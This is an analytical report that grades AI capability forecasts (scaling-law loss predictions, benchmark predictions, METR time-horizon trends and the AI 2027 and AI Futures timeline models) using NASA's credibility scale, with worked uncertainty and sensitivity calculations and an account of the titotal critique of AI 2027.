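The use assessment grades below follow a simplified version of NASA's scale, and a formal assessment would use the full wording. A forecast gets 0 if it falls outside the domain of validation without justification, and 1 if general knowledge gives some reason to think the evidence still applies. It gets 2 if it goes beyond the domain only in a known direction and by a distance that earlier tests have covered. Levels 3 and 4 are for uses mostly or wholly inside the domain.

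To judge input pedigree, the assessor asks whether the forecaster knows the sources of the values used in a particular prediction and has estimated their uncertainty. The assessor asks the same questions about the data used to build the formula when judging data pedigree.

| Factor | Loss | Benchmark | Trend, a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 1 | 0 |

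The loss forecast gets a 2 for use because Delphi has covered a 333-fold jump once with the same recipe. The grade would fall to 1 for a much longer jump, and to 0 if the developer also changed the recipe without new small runs. The forecast is strongest on its inputs, because the developer chooses the numbers of parameters and tokens in advance and Delphi's public logs let anyone check that the run followed the plan. The inputs fall short of level 4 because, before the run, they are planned rather than measured.

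For the benchmark forecast, the planned parameters and tokens are just as well known. But the second stage takes a predicted probability as its input, and Marin's model card does not report how much errors in that probability could change the benchmark score. An assessor who treated both stages as one calculation could reasonably give a 2 or 3. For a finished assistant, the inputs also include the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, which outsiders rarely know.

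The trend forecast gets 0 for its inputs. Its only explicit input is the date, which is known exactly, but the date stands in for compute, data and methods, and the forecaster gives no source for any of these. A forecaster who stated an expected growth rate for each, with a source, could earn level 1.

The starting level is also uncertain. METR treats the human task times behind its time horizons as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were off by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of three and a half months, that would shift the date of reaching any threshold by about four months.

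### A warning for trend forecasts

A grade of 0 for use does not oblige a safety team to throw the forecast away. The team can restrict it to uses in which an error would do little damage, such as bringing a test forward. The warning would then have to name the assumption most likely to fail, give the record of earlier failures and estimate the effect of another one. For a line through METR's time horizons, it could read:

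> This forecast extends the recent trend in METR's time horizon. It assumes that compute, data and training methods will together keep improving at the same pace, which nobody has checked against developers' plans. Similar trends have broken before. The time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up in 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall four to ten times faster in February 2026. The forecast uses a doubling time of three and a half months, so if the pace doubled immediately, the true horizon after six months would be about 3.3 times the forecast. The forecast is unsuitable for use more than six months after the latest measured model, as a reason to postpone a safety test, or as the main evidence that a model will stay below a danger threshold. It needs to be recalculated whenever METR measures a new leading model or changes the test.

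## How uncertain the forecasts are and what they are sensitive to

A warning of this kind covers one source of error, a change in pace. NASA wants analysts to consider every source, and grades their work on two factors. Uncertainty characterization is how well the analyst has identified the sources of error and calculated their effect on the result. Results robustness is how well the analyst knows which inputs the result is sensitive to, meaning those where a small change moves the result a lot.

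### Chance and lack of knowledge

From level 2 upwards, the analyst must classify each source of uncertainty as aleatory (due to chance, like the roll of a die) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether the die is loaded). Rolling the die a thousand times would show whether it is loaded, but the next roll would still be uncertain.

For capability forecasts, one reasonable classification is:

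| Source of error | Mainly due to | What a forecaster can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the large run | Chance | Repeat small runs to measure the spread |
| Test noise (choice of questions, sampling of answers) | Chance | Use more questions or more attempts |
| Fitted constants | Lack of knowledge | Train more small runs over a wider range |
| Choice of formula | Lack of knowledge | Compare formulas on runs kept out of the fit |
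| Future compute, data and methods | Lack of knowledge | Ask for the developer's plans |
| Training after pretraining | Lack of knowledge | Include it in the small experiments |

A scaling law's fitted constants are uncertain partly because of chance differences between the small runs. Once the forecaster has fitted them, any error in them affects every forecast made with that law, so a safety team that forecasts ten dangerous abilities from one scaling law could underestimate all ten. Averaging over many tests tends to cancel chance errors, but it does not cancel errors in the law.

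### A worked example

Suppose a developer's largest run so far has a loss of 2.7, of which 1.7 is irreducible. The other 1.0 shrinks as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.050 that the fit leaves uncertain by 0.005 either way. The developer plans a run with 300 times as much compute:

L = 1.7 + 1.0 × 300^(−0.050) = 2.452

The forecast is 2.431 with an exponent of 0.055 and 2.474 with an exponent of 0.045, or about 2.45 plus or minus 0.02. Recalculating the result at both ends of an input's range is a simple form of uncertainty propagation, which NASA accepts at level 2. Level 3 requires the analyst to propagate all known sources of uncertainty, for example with a Monte Carlo simulation.

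An error of 0.02 is less than 1% of the loss, but about 9% of the predicted drop. It matters much more if the decision depends on a test score. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and the forecast loss is at its midpoint, where the score changes by 5 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss. The forecast score is then 50%, plus or minus about 11 points. If the 0.005 is a standard error, roughly a third of such forecasts would miss by more than those 11 points, even if everything else in the calculation were correct. A 90% interval would extend about 17 points either way.

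The next table adds other sources, with invented sizes, and gives the effect of each in either direction.

| Source | Assumed error | Effect on loss | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of the large run | 0.003 in loss | 0.003 | 1.5 points |
| Test noise | 1,000 questions, one attempt each | None | 1.6 points |
| Exponent | 0.005 | 0.021 | 11 points |
| Irreducible loss | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1 point |
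| Midpoint of the score curve | 0.02 in loss | None | 10 points |

If these errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 15 points. Almost all of it comes from the exponent and the score curve, so using 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would leave the total at about 15.

Changing the assumed irreducible loss has little effect on the forecast because the exponent has to change with it to fit the data. If the irreducible loss were 1.75, the reducible part of the measured loss would be only 0.95, and the exponent would have to be about 0.053 to keep the curve's slope the same at the largest run. The forecast would then be 2.454. Raising the irreducible loss without adjusting the exponent would give 2.464 and overstate the effect about sevenfold. A simulation therefore has to draw the constants in combinations that fit the data.

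None of this covers training after pretraining, which made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. An interval for the pretrained model's score is therefore of little use for predicting the finished assistant's score.

### Why one formula gives too narrow an interval

The calculation above also assumes that the formula is right. Suppose the developer's runs cover a 100-fold range of compute. A power law with no floor can match the original curve at both ends of that range and stay within 0.005 of it in between. With only a few runs, chance differences between seeds could easily hide such a small gap. But at 300 times the compute, the law without a floor predicts a loss of 2.41, outside the interval of 2.43 to 2.47. The predicted score would be about 20 points higher.

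A more careful estimate of the exponent's error would not have revealed this, because the error is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct. The Chinchilla paper's intervals were too narrow because the search for the best fit stopped early. Fixing the search would not have accounted for a wrong formula either.

The problem gets worse if the forecaster tries many formulas and reports only the one that fits best. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, compares this to a familiar mistake in finance. It draws on Saks's experience of building automated trading systems that did very well on past data and then failed proper tests. If a trader tries 200 worthless strategies whose past results vary only by chance, the best will typically look about 2.7 standard deviations better than average. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by reducing a strategy's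 ratio of return to risk according to how many strategies the trader tried. Saks adapts this correction to widen the intervals of capability forecasts.

Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted publicly that the correction would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. The book reports the failure prominently and attributes it to a threshold chosen by intuition.

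The failed prediction does not show how much wider the intervals should be. In the worked example, widening the interval by a factor of 1.285 would give a range of 2.42 to 2.48, which still excludes the rival formula's 2.41, while a factor of 2.3 would include it. Saks also acknowledges that the financial method assumes a stable series of independent results, which capability progress is not, and that forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried. Forecasters could easily fix the second problem by listing every formula they try and publishing the forecast from each.

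### How often intervals contain the result

The most direct check on forecast intervals is their coverage, the share of later results that fall inside them. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the results.

Hu and colleagues checked how often later results fell within the range forecast by their neural network, which predicts five percentiles of a model's future score instead of a single figure. In training the network to predict the 90th percentile, they penalized a result above the prediction nine times as heavily as one equally far below, so the average penalty is lowest when only a tenth of results exceed the prediction. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of later results, close to the intended 80%.

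This is encouraging, but the test was limited. The results came from 18 training runs, and scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where scores within each run moved together perfectly, the standard error of the measured coverage would be about 9 points. The test also leaves out forecasts made before a run begins, which the network cannot make.

Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage on particular tests. The network's typical error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ, so a single interval width would be far too wide for HellaSwag or too narrow for BoolQ. The standard curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones, so an interval based on familiar families would be much too narrow for unfamiliar ones.

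If no one has studied coverage, a forecaster can make a rough interval from past errors. Van Adrichem and colleagues had a median error of 4.3 points with hints, so half of their forecasts missed by more. That figure comes from only a few model families, so it is a poor guide to how large the worst misses could be.

Other work tries to reduce the noise. *Signal and Noise*, by Heineman and colleagues, compares how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones with how much its scores fluctuate during training. Scaling forecasts were more accurate on the less noisy benchmarks. The team recommends averaging scores over several checkpoints, dropping noisy parts of a test, and measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints also help, with one hinted attempt per problem ranking nearly identical models as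 accurately as five ordinary attempts. In the worked example, less noise in the large model's score would barely narrow the interval. Less noise in the small models' scores could help much more, because it would reduce the uncertainty in the curve that converts loss into a score.

Coverage is hardest to measure for trend forecasts. A forecaster who makes one forecast a year would need well over a decade to tell whether their intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time or only 60%.

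### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model that forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

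The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate from a starting value of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on) sum to 4.5/0.10, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. This would take 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and 30 months if each took 15% less.

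The original model treated the 10% and the 15 minutes as exact and drew its other inputs at random over many simulations. It falls short of NASA's level 3, although the random draws resemble the propagation described there, because level 3 requires all known sources of uncertainty and the model left out one of the most influential.

titotal then fitted two curves, each with three constants, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique also describes six possible trends, none of which titotal endorses, and compares when each would reach the thresholds that two of the model's forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder:

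| Assumed trend | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The pace increases gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

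The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, but switching between them changes the forecast date by at most four years. The choice of trend affects the date much more.

#### The reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several corrections. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it implied a much larger speedup of research since 2022 than one of the model's own authors believed in. The team traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. This fix, others suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

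The team defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. It also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to a nanosecond should lengthen the first doubling time too, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is fair, but it means an analyst cannot test those two inputs separately.

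The argument also does not establish how sharply the trend will bend. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, tried to estimate this from experience of coding projects. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. In the original model, a constant rate of 7% would put the infinite horizon 64 months away, and 30% would put it 15 months away. The team chose 8% for its next model, partly because 30% fit past data poorly, and said it was still highly uncertain about the shape of the curve.

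*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says much of the dispute is over how closely a model should match past data, and considers some of titotal's demands excessive. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has strong theory or validation. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make these decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

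NASA's standard sets no minimum level for any credibility factor, but it requires analysts to determine and report the levels. Under that rule the team could publish an uncertain model, and its more serious fault was how it presented the result. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. The write-up also showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgment. The team agreed that it should have made both points clearer.

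#### The revised model

In December 2025 the group released a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up AI research, and less came from new evidence. If improving a model's equations can move its forecast by years, the forecast's uncertainty interval should allow for further improvements.

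With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Engineers often add a similar margin, and NASA requires them to record both the margin and the uncertainties it is meant to cover. Lifland published both, but chose the sizes of the adjustments by judgment, and the group says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data.

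### Counting the known sensitivities

NASA grades results robustness by the share of inputs whose effect on the result the analyst has measured. Less than 20% ("few") is level 2, 20% to 50% ("many") is level 3, and more than 50% ("most") is level 4. Levels 3 and 4 also require the analyst to know many or most of the strongest sensitivities and to have tested some inputs in combination.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026). An analyst would have to measure the effects of at least seven for them to count as "many" and at least 17 for "most". But their effects differ greatly. Kwa reports that the parameter that sets how much easier each doubling becomes could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

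Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It uses compute and software efficiency to calculate what share of AI research tasks AI can perform, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges. Two had large effects: how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and how much more efficient AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. Kwa tested all eight parameters but few combinations of them, so level 3 seems fair.

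A model with fewer parameters is easier to examine, but it may have fewer because it leaves things out. METR's model assumes that the accelerating growth at the centre of the AI 2027 dispute does not happen, so its sensitivity analysis cannot show how much that assumption matters. Kwa thinks testing the model on earlier years is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

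Large models may have many parameters whose combined effects go untested. Saks points out that Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take over intellectual work has about 70 parameters, and that its published analysis varies only some of them, one at a time. Seventy parameters form 2,415 pairs. The analyst doesn't need to test every pair, but should at least test the parameters with the largest effects together.

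### The grades for uncertainty and robustness

These grades are again one reading of NASA's definitions, applied to the same three examples as before.

| Factor | Loss | Benchmark | Trend, a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty characterization | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Results robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three forecasts get level 1 for uncertainty because people have identified its main sources but have not combined them into an interval. For Delphi's loss, the repeated runs measure the effect of the seed, but Marin does not appear to have published an interval that also covers the constants and the choice of formula. A calculation like the worked example, with measured errors instead of invented ones, would bring it to level 2. The benchmark forecast would need the same calculation for the curve that turns a predicted probability into a score. For the trend forecast, ErnestScribbler has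 measured the effect of errors in the human task times, but nobody has defensibly estimated the largest source of uncertainty, a change in the pace of progress.

The loss forecast does better on robustness because its formula is short enough for anyone to calculate the effect of each constant. Mlodozeniec and Frei also measured the effect of varying all the constants together. An assessor who also counted the training recipe's settings as inputs might choose level 2 instead.

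The effects of errors in Delphi's score curve are known only by analogy with other studies, such as Lourie and colleagues' comparisons of different training texts. This matches NASA's wording for level 1.

Level 2 describes the trend forecast better than level 4, because the analyst knows the effects of a few inputs and has left out most of the important ones. The pace of AI progress depends on compute, data and training methods, and the straight line includes none of them. An analyst could still claim level 4 by counting parameters, since the line has only two, the starting level and the slope, and varying both covers 100% of them. This is a weakness of counting parameters, because the factor is meant to show what the real system is sensitive to.
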